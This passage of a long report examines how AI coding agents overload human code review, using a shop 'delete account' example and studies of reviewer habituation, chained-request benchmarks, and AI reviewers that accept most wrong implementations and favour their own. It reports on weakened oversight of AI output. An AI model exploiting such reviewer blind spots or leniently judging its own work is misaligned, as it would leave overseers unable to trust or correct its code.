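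Over the same period, the share of changes that Meta's engineers reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues conclude that Meta writes code faster than people there can review it. The company has begun to let an automated system approve some lower-risk changes. These figures illustrate a review backlog at a very large company, but they are weaker evidence of cause than the Harvard estimates because they compare one year with the next at a single company, without a group of similar firms that had no agents.

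The sources disagree about whether agents make individual changes larger. At Meta, the average size doubled. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from the developer-analytics company DX, reports that the median pull request grew by 64 percent. The August version of the Harvard study found no significant change in size, according to Pipeline Mag. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. The Meta and DX figures describe growth over time, whereas the Harvard study subtracts growth that also occurred at firms without agents.

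The likely explanation for longer reviews depends on whether the changes have grown. If they have not, reviewers are probably finding more to object to in each one, which Pipeline Mag takes to mean that agents submit less finished drafts. If changes have doubled in size, as at Meta, reviewers have more to read. These situations call for different remedies, but both leave reviewers less time for the next change in the queue.

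### Why adding reviewers helps only partly

A firm can respond to a queue by raising capacity, and many did. In the November version, the economists estimate that after firms adopted agents, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. The extra review labour probably explains why the time to approval at these firms rose by a little over half and not by far more. A 35.7 percent rise in arrivals would take the illustrative team from 8 changes a day to almost 11, and if its capacity stayed at 10, its backlog would grow every day.

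Reviewers are also hard to swap. According to Woodruff, 82.8 percent of reviews in the November data came from someone who already knew the code. A firm with forty engineers may have two who understand its payment system, so payment changes mostly wait for those two, even when other engineers are free. One junior engineer told the Harvard economists about a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week. An agent writing at the illustrative rate of 3,000 lines an hour would produce 120,000 lines in the 40-hour week between two such reviews.

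Developers may not want to do the extra review either. Houck cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7 percent of their time on review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45 percent of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from that finding.

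AI code review has not clearly removed the bottleneck so far. About 79 percent of the firms in the November data had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This correlation could hide a real benefit if the teams with the worst queues were the first to try the tools.

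More requests may also reach the queue. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to sort through proposed features before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Gill thinks that filter is gone and only review remains. He has a product to sell, but his point matters for specification errors because a product manager who asked what "delete" should mean before assigning the work could have exposed the misunderstanding before any code existed.

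### Could slower review be a good sign?

Woodruff draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same study. In an essay published two days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams handle large amounts of code by approving it without reading much of it, and that teams using AI "ship more and what they ship breaks more." The study's November version changed Woodruff's mind on both points. Reviews had become longer and drew more comments. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate was a slight fall.

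On this reading, the delay suggests that code review is working. Firms receive many more pull requests, some of them worse than before, and reviewers hold back the bad ones, so customers get slightly more software with no increase in reported bugs. According to Jellyfish, the preliminary version of the study also found no apparent loss of quality. Review times rose by more than half, whereas one would expect them to fall if reviewers were approving changes without proper checks.

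Woodruff worries more about how firms will respond to the delay. The economists simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues to improve at its present pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. These projections depend on the model's assumptions about AI progress, but a manager who sees them has a strong reason to demand faster approvals. A team can meet that demand with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving changes that nobody has understood, and Woodruff points out that both look the same on a chart of approval times.

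The case for the safeguard is strong for reported bugs, though the firms may not be typical. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay to analyse their engineering work are more disciplined than most. The study also has no data on outages. One interviewed engineer described outages that followed AI-generated changes. The company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens reviews even if the code is no worse than before, and the study's estimate of the effect of adopting agents includes the effect of the rule.

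A working safeguard can still leave a lot of code to reconsider. A reviewer who catches the deactivation switch after three days has protected the shop's customers from it. But if the agent spent those days adding features that depend on the switch, the owner still has to deal with that work. Stable bug reports are therefore little evidence of how much code a team had to redo before release, because they reflect what reached users.

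Bug reports are also a poor guide to specification errors that reach users, because someone has to notice an error before reporting it. Users can see a failed payment or a crashed page, but not an address that should have been erased from the shop's database. Even when someone discovers the problem, the team may log "erase the address as well" in Jira as a feature request rather than a bug.

Timing is also a problem, because the November data end in August 2026, and a firm that adopted agents that spring had only a few months to discover its misunderstandings. A crash may produce a report on the day of the release, but the shop might not discover the stored addresses until a former customer receives one of its advertisements a year later. The shop would then log one complaint, whether the agent had written 100 or 100,000 lines of code on top of the deactivation switch.

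## Why reviewers miss specification errors in large changes

A reviewer can catch the mistake in the deactivation switch before it reaches the shop's customers, but only if they know that the owner wanted the personal data erased, and that requirement isn't in the pull request. The reviewer is less likely to find out when the change is large, because reading it takes time they could have spent asking the owner.

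### What a reviewer can and cannot see

Code-hosting sites display a pull request as a diff, which lists the lines the author added or removed, along with a few unchanged lines around each edit. A written description accompanies it, and the agent often writes that too. A careful reviewer might check the account-deletion feature like this:

| Part of the change | Reviewer's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
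| Field marking accounts as active or inactive | Do existing customers start as active? | Yes |
| "Delete my account" button | Can customers close only their own account? | Yes |
| Sign-in page | Does it turn away inactive customers? | Yes |
| Tests | Do they press the button and confirm that sign-in fails? | Yes |

These are sensible questions, and the code passes on all of them. But the agent never edited the code that handles addresses and payment cards, so that code isn't in the diff. The feature lacks an instruction to erase the data, and no line in the diff shows a reviewer that it's missing.

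The error also lacks the inconsistencies that usually reveal a bug. A routine that erased only the first address would conflict with its own name or with the description. In the deactivation switch, the field, the button, the sign-in check and the tests all treat a deleted account as one nobody can sign in to, so a reviewer looking for contradictions finds none. If the agent adds a closure e-mail and a staff page listing inactive customers, those will be consistent with the rest, and the larger change may look even more convincing.

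Maddila, Rashik and colleagues at Meta (2026) have tried to supply the missing information. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, they point out that reviewers can't tell from a traditional diff what a change was for or whether the agent achieved it. They call the gap between a developer's intent and an agent's code "drift", which includes solving the wrong problem and omitting something the developer required. When they built a test for AI reviewers, they used human review comments as the right answers but dropped any that a reviewer could not have made from the diff alone. They would probably have dropped a comment such as "this should also erase the address".

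AI reviewers have the same difficulty. In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they caught between 0 and 100 percent of planted bugs, depending on how much unstated knowledge of the subject detecting a bug required.

Reviewers struggled with missing context long before AI agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a 2013 study at Microsoft which found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. It also cites 2009 research showing that most defects found in review concerned how easy the code was to understand and modify, rather than the program's visible behavior.

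Meta's reviewers seem to concentrate more on behaviour. Maddila and colleagues sorted a sample of human comments that had led to code changes into six themes. Correctness and reliability accounted for 44.4 percent of the comments, and design for 3.6 percent. No theme is specifically for comments on whether a change solves the right problem. Those comments may fall under correctness or design, so the figures don't measure how often reviewers make them.

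### How fast people can read code

In the 1970s, Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal inspections, in which a team had to find and fix errors in a piece of work before it could pass a checkpoint. He argued that errors cost more to fix the later they are fixed. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory adapted his method and inspected requirements and designs as well as code. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 of the laboratory's inspections. Defects were densest in the requirements, and their density fell exponentially as the work approached code.

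A page of requirements is not directly comparable with a page of code, and the early inspections presumably removed errors that would otherwise have reached the code. But the laboratory's inspectors could discuss the requirements before anyone built on them. The reviewer of an agent's pull request may be the first person to check anything, after the agent has turned its interpretation of the request into code.

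Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. They found that review speed affected the share of defects caught, even after accounting for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. They still missed many, even though they knew what they had meant to build.

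A larger study followed 50 developers at the network-equipment maker Cisco for ten months, ending in 2006. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*, they did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. The study recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

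Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco used, ran the study. Large changes may also contain long stretches of routine code with fewer defects, which could explain the drop in defects found. Still, the study's recommended limits are close to those from other sources. Google tells its engineers that 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large, according to guidance quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023).

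An agent that writes 3,000 lines an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier, quickly exceeds these limits. A person reading 400 lines an hour needs seven and a half hours, spread over eight sittings, to read an hour of its output. At 200 lines an hour, it takes 15 hours. The typical developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. The gap is wide, although the limits from 2006 and 2009 are only a rough guide because reviewers now have better search tools and AI summaries.

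Reading code more slowly helps reviewers catch implementation errors much more than specification errors. A reviewer could spend all 15 hours on the shop's code without learning that the owner wanted the addresses gone. A five-minute conversation with the owner would reveal this, but only if the reviewer had a reason to ask.

### Attention in large changes

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change, which raises the risk of missing defects there. In *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, Baum and colleagues expected larger and more complex changes to increase a reviewer's mental load and so worsen the review. They tested this and related ideas with 50 developers and concluded, as quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, that "review effectiveness is higher for smaller code changes".

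Reviewers also miss defects in changes spread across a codebase. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared security defects that reviewers of Google's Chromium OS caught with ones they missed. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change affected several directories. They were less likely to miss one when the change was labeled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made them more cautious. They have no such warning when a new feature works as they try it.

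Reviewers also accept incorrect corrections more often when the code is complex. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) found this in a study of 385 participants, who reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed correction they could accept or reject. Whether the proposal was labelled as written by a person or by AI had no statistically supported effect.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) complicates the case against large changes. It compared reviews of large changes with reviews of the same work split into coherent parts. Splitting reduced the number of false alarms, but reviewers found no more defects and understood the reason for the change no better. In the shop example, an agent could split the deactivation switch into four pull requests. Each would be quicker to read, but the reviewer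 would see four sound changes, none of which erases an address, because splitting the work doesn't supply the missing requirement.

### Passing tests and tidy descriptions

A reviewer with too much to read looks for quick signs of quality, such as passing tests and a clear description. But if an agent misunderstood the specification, its tests may contain the same error as its code. A clear description may also affect how people read the code.

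The Cisco study raised this concern about human authors. In about 15 percent of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found barely any defects in these cases. Authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers might have checked only that the code matched the notes, without asking whether the code should be there. The researchers read 300 such reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the codebase.

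That reassurance may not extend to agents. The Cisco developers had to go back over their own reasoning to explain it, but a developer can submit an agent's description without going over anything. Suppose the shop's pull request reads, "Customers can now delete their account. Deleted accounts can no longer sign in." A reviewer who compares those sentences with the code will find that they match.

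In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Nearly 65 percent said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less. When doubts remained, 43.9 percent would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-authored one. Respondents were also less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for approving an AI-authored change, and more likely to consider it enough to reason through the critical cases themselves (55.2 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for human-authored changes).

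This extra care should catch more implementation errors. It helps less with specification errors, because reviewers choose the critical cases based on their own understanding of the feature. A reviewer who also takes "delete" to mean "deactivate" may think of a customer with an unpaid order or one signed in on two devices, and the code may handle both correctly. Blocking changes when in doubt doesn't help if the reviewer has no doubts. People may also be less cautious than they say, since the AI label made no clear difference to decisions in the experiment with 385 participants.

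### What reviewers at one large company report

Newman and colleagues' November 2026 study gives the most detailed account of these difficulties in practice. They don't name the company they studied, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the other did the research as an intern there. They first interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then based an anonymous survey on the themes from those interviews. They e-mailed it to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 gave usable answers, a response rate of about 9 percent.

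Each respondent saw only some of the questions. Between 638 and 905 people reported how often they encountered each difficulty. Between 242 and 317 people who had reviewed code professionally before AI-assisted authoring compared that period with the present.

| Difficulty | Met at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% | Increase |
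| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% | Increase |
| Review was less thorough than intended | 35% | 47% | 19% | Increase |
| Spent extra time on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% | Increase |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% | Increase |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% | Increase |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% | Not significant |
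| Code broke style or architectural conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% | Not significant |
| Author's reasoning was missing | 25% | 31% | 33% | Not significant |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% | Decrease |

Respondents reported that pull requests come with fuller descriptions than before and that unconventional code is no more common, but that reviewers more often meet authors who can't explain their own changes. Descriptions can improve even when authors understand less, because an agent can write a good description for a developer who hasn't read the code. One interviewee described asking authors why they hadn't done something differently and hearing, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

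That answer removes one way of finding specification errors. If the shop feature's author has thought about the customer table, a reviewer can ask why the addresses are still there, and the author may realise that nobody asked the owner. An author who has only passed on the agent's work may have no answer, or may ask the agent, which will explain its own reading of "delete". Forty-four percent of respondents also said that authors now discuss design with reviewers less often before writing code, while 20 percent disagreed. Reviewers therefore have to cover some questions that people used to settle before writing code.

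Subtly incorrect code can also come from fixing one problem without knowing what else people need from the software. An interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people view their mail about 99 percent of the time. The team noticed only after merging the fix. Other interviewees said that such changes often pass their tests, and that foreseeing the damage takes knowledge of the subject.

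Most respondents now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, which is encouraging. But the researchers did not measure whether this effort succeeds, and they suggest that some of it may go into working out what a change is meant to do, which has become harder to see. Reviewers may also struggle to sustain the effort, since more than half said that review drained them more than before and that they had less patience and focus for it.

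These results come from one company and rest on what people remember and choose to report. Developers who are unhappy with review may have been more likely to answer. Experiences also seem to vary. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who didn't properly address review comments, while survey respondents said both had become less common. The interviewees reviewed far more code than most, so they may encounter careless authors more often.

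### How people review agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4 percent of them. AI tools alone reviewed another 22.7 percent, and a person visibly took part in only 15.9 percent.

The difference between how people treat agents' and humans' pull requests is smaller than those figures suggest. In projects that had both, people visibly took part in 30.1 percent of the agents' and 30.8 percent of the humans'. Duma and colleagues also warn that a maintainer may read and accept a change without commenting, which their data would count as no review.

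The content of human comments differed much more. About 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with less than 2 percent on human-authored pull requests. Such an instruction can improve the code without changing how the agent interprets the task. The researchers' category for ordinary human review also includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so not all of the remaining comments are careful criticism.

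Other data suggest that reviewers scrutinize AI-written code more closely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers had 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The Harvard study likewise found more comments per pull request after firms adopted agents.

Scrutiny may fade with experience, though. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. They divided each person's reviews into ten chronological stages. From the first stage to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. People whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

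Yu and colleagues tested several explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier changes probably don't account for the rise. Approval of human-authored pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The typical wait for review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute mainly to longer queues. They consider habituation the most likely cause of the rise, with people inspecting less after many uneventful reviews. The Chromium OS study found a similar pattern before coding agents existed, as developers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to spot security defects.

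But Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and the agents were updated during 2025. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. None of these studies counted the specification errors that reviewers missed, which would require knowing what the person behind each request wanted. Better code would do little to prevent such errors from getting through, because reviewers question changes less often when they see fewer faulty lines, and a specification error like the deactivation switch can occur without any faulty lines.

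## What happens when later code is built on an unnoticed mistake

Suppose the shop has released its "Delete my account" button, and nobody has noticed that the personal data stays in the database. Over the next few weeks, the owner asks an agent for three more features. The first is a way for former customers to come back. The agent finds their records still in the customer table, so it makes the login page reactivate an inactive record when the customer signs in. The second is a newsletter, which the agent sends to every customer marked as active. The third is an export of all customers for the company that prints the shop's catalogue. The agent exports the customer table, including the addresses of people who had asked the shop to delete their data.

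Each feature works when the owner tries it. The agent didn't have to guess again what "delete" means, because the existing code already defined it and nothing marked that definition as a guess. The login page, the mailing list and the export now all depend on the original misreading.

Rewriting the button is no longer enough to correct the mistake. If a developer makes the button erase the data, returning customers can't sign in and the tests for that feature fail. Somebody then has to ask the owner what "coming back" should mean for a customer whose data is gone. The change also doesn't remove the addresses that the printing company already has.

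### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how unnoticed mistakes affect later work. They built a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests each. Each request corresponds to a change that the project's developers made and the tests they added for it. A language model used those tests to write a specification, typically about 500 words long, and models from three different families had to agree that it contained enough information to pass the tests.

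Each request gives the agent one specification in a new conversation, and the agent works on the codebase that resulted from the previous request. It edits the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits when it considers the request done. A separate program then runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent is never shown the results, and it receives the next request whether or not the tests pass. Failing the new request's tests counts as a silent miss, and breaking a test that passed before counts as a regression.

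Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average they completed 95 percent of requests taken one at a time, but only 51 percent of chains.

| Outcome for a chain | Average of ten models | Claude Opus 5.5 (best) | Claude Opus 4.8 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass after request 20 | 51% | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| As above, with no request missed and no test broken on the way | 39% | 55.8% | 27.5% |
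| At least one of eight attempts ends with all tests passing | 71% | 83.9% | 60.0% |

### Why 95 percent becomes 51 percent

Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of completing each request, and one result does not affect the next, its chance of completing all 20 without a failure is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

That is close to the 39 percent of chains the agents finished without a fault. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the calculation with each model's own rate of first failures, roughly 3 to 6 percent per request, and came within 3 percentage points of the observed result for every model. This first-failure rate was no lower at the end of a chain than at the beginning.

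The ten models' first attempts make up 2,800 runs. In 1,079 of them (39 percent), nothing went wrong at any point. In another 360 (13 percent), something failed, but every test passed after request 20 because the agent had fixed the fault during later work without being told about it. Together, these 1,439 runs are the 51 percent that ended with all tests passing. Of all the tests that failed during a run, only 27 percent ever passed again, usually within one or two requests.

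The calculation also assumes that every request is equally hard, which is not true of real projects. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 chains and all ten succeeded on 46. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of each would be less than one. A 5 percent average failure rate can therefore include a few requests that almost every agent gets wrong.

Independent failures alone would leave only 36 percent of chains without a fault, so the fall from 95 to 51 percent does not show that one mistake makes the next more likely. Cuadron and Gupta needed controlled comparisons to show that.

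### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone had checked it

An agent working late in a chain of requests builds on code that an agent wrote and that may contain mistakes. Either the authorship or the mistakes could make the next request harder. To test the effect of authorship, the researchers gave models the same request on two versions of a project, one written by its developers and the other by the model itself, which retried each step until it passed. Both versions had passed all the hidden tests so far. Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request averaged only 1 percentage point lower on the model's own code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

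This comparison leaves out the projects where a model never produced a version that passed, between 40 and 64 of the 140, so it may make the agents look better than they are. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found a larger difference, with success on later tasks up to 13.1 percent lower on agent-written code. The clearest predictors of those failures were subtle differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. Tests can easily miss such details, so agent code that has passed its tests may still cause problems later.

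Cuadron and Gupta let five models continue after a silent miss and counted how often the next request failed its own tests. They compared this with the failure rate after a request that passed. Requests that follow a miss may simply be harder, so three of the models also attempted those requests on the developers' correct code.

| Model | Next request fails after a pass | Next request fails after a silent miss | Same requests fail on the developers' code |
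|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not measured |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not measured |

On average, the failure rate nearly tripled after an unnoticed mistake, rising by 18 percentage points. Harder requests explain about 9 points of the rise for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The remaining difference was 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, though the Fable 5 figure could be due to chance. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code did not help, so the agent's memory of its earlier work is not the only cause.

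Requests also failed more often as faults accumulated. With one unrepaired fault in the codebase, 13 to 22 percent failed, and with five or more, 67 to 93 percent did. Chains with many faults were already going badly for other reasons, so these figures do not isolate the effect of each additional fault.

### How agents break their own earlier work

In 44 percent of chains that went wrong, the first failure included a regression. Most of these regressions broke something the agent had built, typically about three requests earlier.

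One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels written above a function to give it extra behaviour. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9, given in a new conversation, asked it to make the three decorators work together on one function. The agent looked for older behaviour to preserve, but it saw that the decorators had arrived in the latest commit and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It redesigned them, and the two decorators stopped registering commands when used alone. The 41 tests it could see for that part of the program passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

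The agent could see what the code did but not which behaviours somebody had asked for, so it discarded a real requirement. In the shop, an agent with the same information keeps an accidental behaviour and builds on it.

The agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions, but their own tests gave little protection. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3 percent failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions.

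### Asking another agent to judge the result

A second agent might catch mistakes the first one missed. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. Each reviewer could write and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

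The reviewers were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19 percent of pairs. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52 percent of other models'.

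This was a hard test because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished. Reviewers would presumably do better on drafts with more obvious faults, and the test doesn't measure how well AI review works in a team's daily practice. But the subtler mistakes are the ones that matter in an unattended chain, since the obvious ones are more likely to have been fixed before submission.

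### What one message from outside can repair

The researchers then supplied the missing check. After each failed request except the last, they told the agent that external verification had failed and that it should fix the code. The agent got one repair attempt, in a new conversation with the failed request's specification. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points.

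A successful repair seems to remove the later harm too. In a version of the experiment that kept one conversation going for the whole chain, the next request failed 3 to 12 percent of the time after a successful repair and 23 to 31 percent of the time after a failed one. The faults that agents repaired may have been milder to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

Telling the agent which tests had failed helped much more than giving it only the bare message. The table shows the share of missed requests that agents repaired.

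| Model | Conversation | One bare message | One message naming the failing tests | Bare message repeated after each failed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Continued | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after eight rounds |
| Kimi K3 | Continued | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after eight rounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after four rounds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | New | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after four rounds |

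In a continued conversation, the bare message took about three rounds to achieve what one specific message did, and in new conversations even four rounds were not enough. However, naming the tests also led agents to change more code, and for the two models in new conversations, those repairs broke working behaviour more often (about 12 percent of rounds, compared with 5 to 7 percent). For the shop owner, the equivalent of naming a test would be saying "a deleted customer's address is still in the database" instead of "that's wrong".

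A person who checks an agent's work will sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains, using one continuous conversation per chain. GPT-5.6 completed 60 percent of chains with accurate messages, and 58 percent when the researchers also rejected one correct submission in ten at random. When they rejected half of the correct submissions, it completed 47 percent, barely more than the 44 percent it completed with no messages. GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern. A single false alarm rarely did harm, because about 98 percent of the needless repair rounds left the code passing.

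False alarms did more damage in new conversations, where the agent has to work out again what it should fix. When one in ten alarms was false, 3.5 to 11.4 percent of the needless repair rounds broke a passing test, depending on the model. Even so, any change in the final completion rate was small enough that it could be due to chance. Speaking up is therefore usually worth the risk when the owner is fairly sure that something is wrong, but objecting to everything is not.

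### Other benchmarks of successive requests

Earlier in 2026, Deng, Chen and colleagues found a similar decline with older models in *SWE-Milestone*, where agents worked through 98 development goals in seven real projects. Scores fell from above 80 percent on isolated tasks to at most 38 percent when agents built on their own earlier work, and early errors spread to later tasks faster than the agents fixed them. The scores reflect both new features delivered and old behaviour preserved, so they are not comparable with the share of chains completed in BOBA-Bench. Unlike Cuadron and Gupta, Deng and colleagues did not separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of agent-written code.

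*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how design decisions affect later code. Agents started from an empty folder and repeatedly extended their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a search tool for Python code and later has to support other programming languages. If it has written Python-specific rules throughout the program, each new language forces a rewrite, even though the first version was correct. The best model passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of steps, and no model solved a whole problem. Excluding tests carried over from earlier steps raised the best result to only 28.1 percent, so inherited failures do not explain most of the difficulty.

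The code also got harder to work with. In 77 percent of runs, more of the program's complexity became concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Instructions to write clean code improved the first version, but the code then deteriorated about as fast as it did without them. This deterioration seems to conflict with the finding that verified agent code is nearly as good a base as human code. The results may differ because BOBA-Bench agents inherit a project whose developers have already made the main design decisions, whereas SlopCodeBench agents make all of them.

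In both benchmarks, the agent gets no reports of what went wrong. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by adding requirements in stages and having a simulated user report failures. Twelve models completed 40.3 percent of 61 tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6 percent when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1 percent when they also received failure reports. The staged versions gave the agents more rounds of work, which probably explains part of the improvement.

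Agents had trouble recovering even when problems were reported to them. Only 15.4 percent of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections, and 11.4 percent of requirements that had been working failed again at a later check. In about a fifth of cases where an agent fixed the reported problem, another stated requirement was still unmet. A user who checks only the reported problem can easily miss the unmet requirement.

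### Missed requirements and misread intent

BOBA-Bench measures whether agents implement what a specification says and keep earlier behaviour working, not whether they understand what somebody wanted. Its version of the account-deletion request would state that the personal data must be deleted, and a hidden test would check whether the address was gone. An agent that left the address in place would have missed a written requirement, but the shop's agent was never given one.

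The benchmark probably contains some accidental exceptions. A model re-examined 1,733 doubtful failures and attributed 795 of them, about 17 percent of all failed requests, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. In some of these cases, the specification may not have given the agent enough information to pass the test. Those cases would be closer to the shop owner's situation, but they would also make the agents look less capable than they are.

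The setting is also narrower than most software work. Half of the projects had fewer than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began, and no person has yet checked the specifications. Of the 20 requests, the longest sequence in which each used something an earlier one had introduced was typically about six requests long.

A specification error can also cause harm without causing the failures that BOBA-Bench counts. The newsletter and the new login page work on top of the deactivation switch, so a test of either feature would pass. Later requests need not become any harder, and an agent could complete all 20 while adding more code that depends on the wrong meaning of "delete". The harm appears only when someone corrects that meaning and has to rework everything that depends on it, and none of these benchmarks measures that rework.

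The repair results have a similar limit. In the experiments, hidden tests determined when the agent received a message, but the shop has no such tests. The owner would have to check the database, preferably before asking for the catalogue export.

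## Why a model becomes harder to correct as the work goes on

Suppose that three weeks after the release, the shop owner finds the address of someone who had deleted their account in the customer table, and tells the agent that deletion has to erase personal data. On the first day, that correction would have changed a few dozen lines. Now the agent may be working from a long conversation about inactive accounts, four features treat deletion as a status, and the owner may have forgotten how those features fit together. Each of these can make the correction harder.

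### How early answers shape later ones

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a model receives a task's details bit by bit. They split each of 600 complete requests, for code, database queries, arithmetic and other work, into pieces. The first piece gives only the general goal, such as finding how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add details, such as how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model was free to answer or ask questions.

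The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, scores were 39 percent lower when a request arrived piece by piece than when it arrived all at once. Rewording the request into pieces explains little of the loss, because models kept 95 percent of their original score when they received the same pieces together as a list. The models could often still do the task, but much less dependably. Their best runs got only 16 percent worse, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

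The models tended to offer a full solution before they had the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions. When given new facts, they adjusted the earlier attempt instead of reconsidering it, and their answers grew longer. An agent that is told about the invoices after building a deactivation switch is in much the same position.

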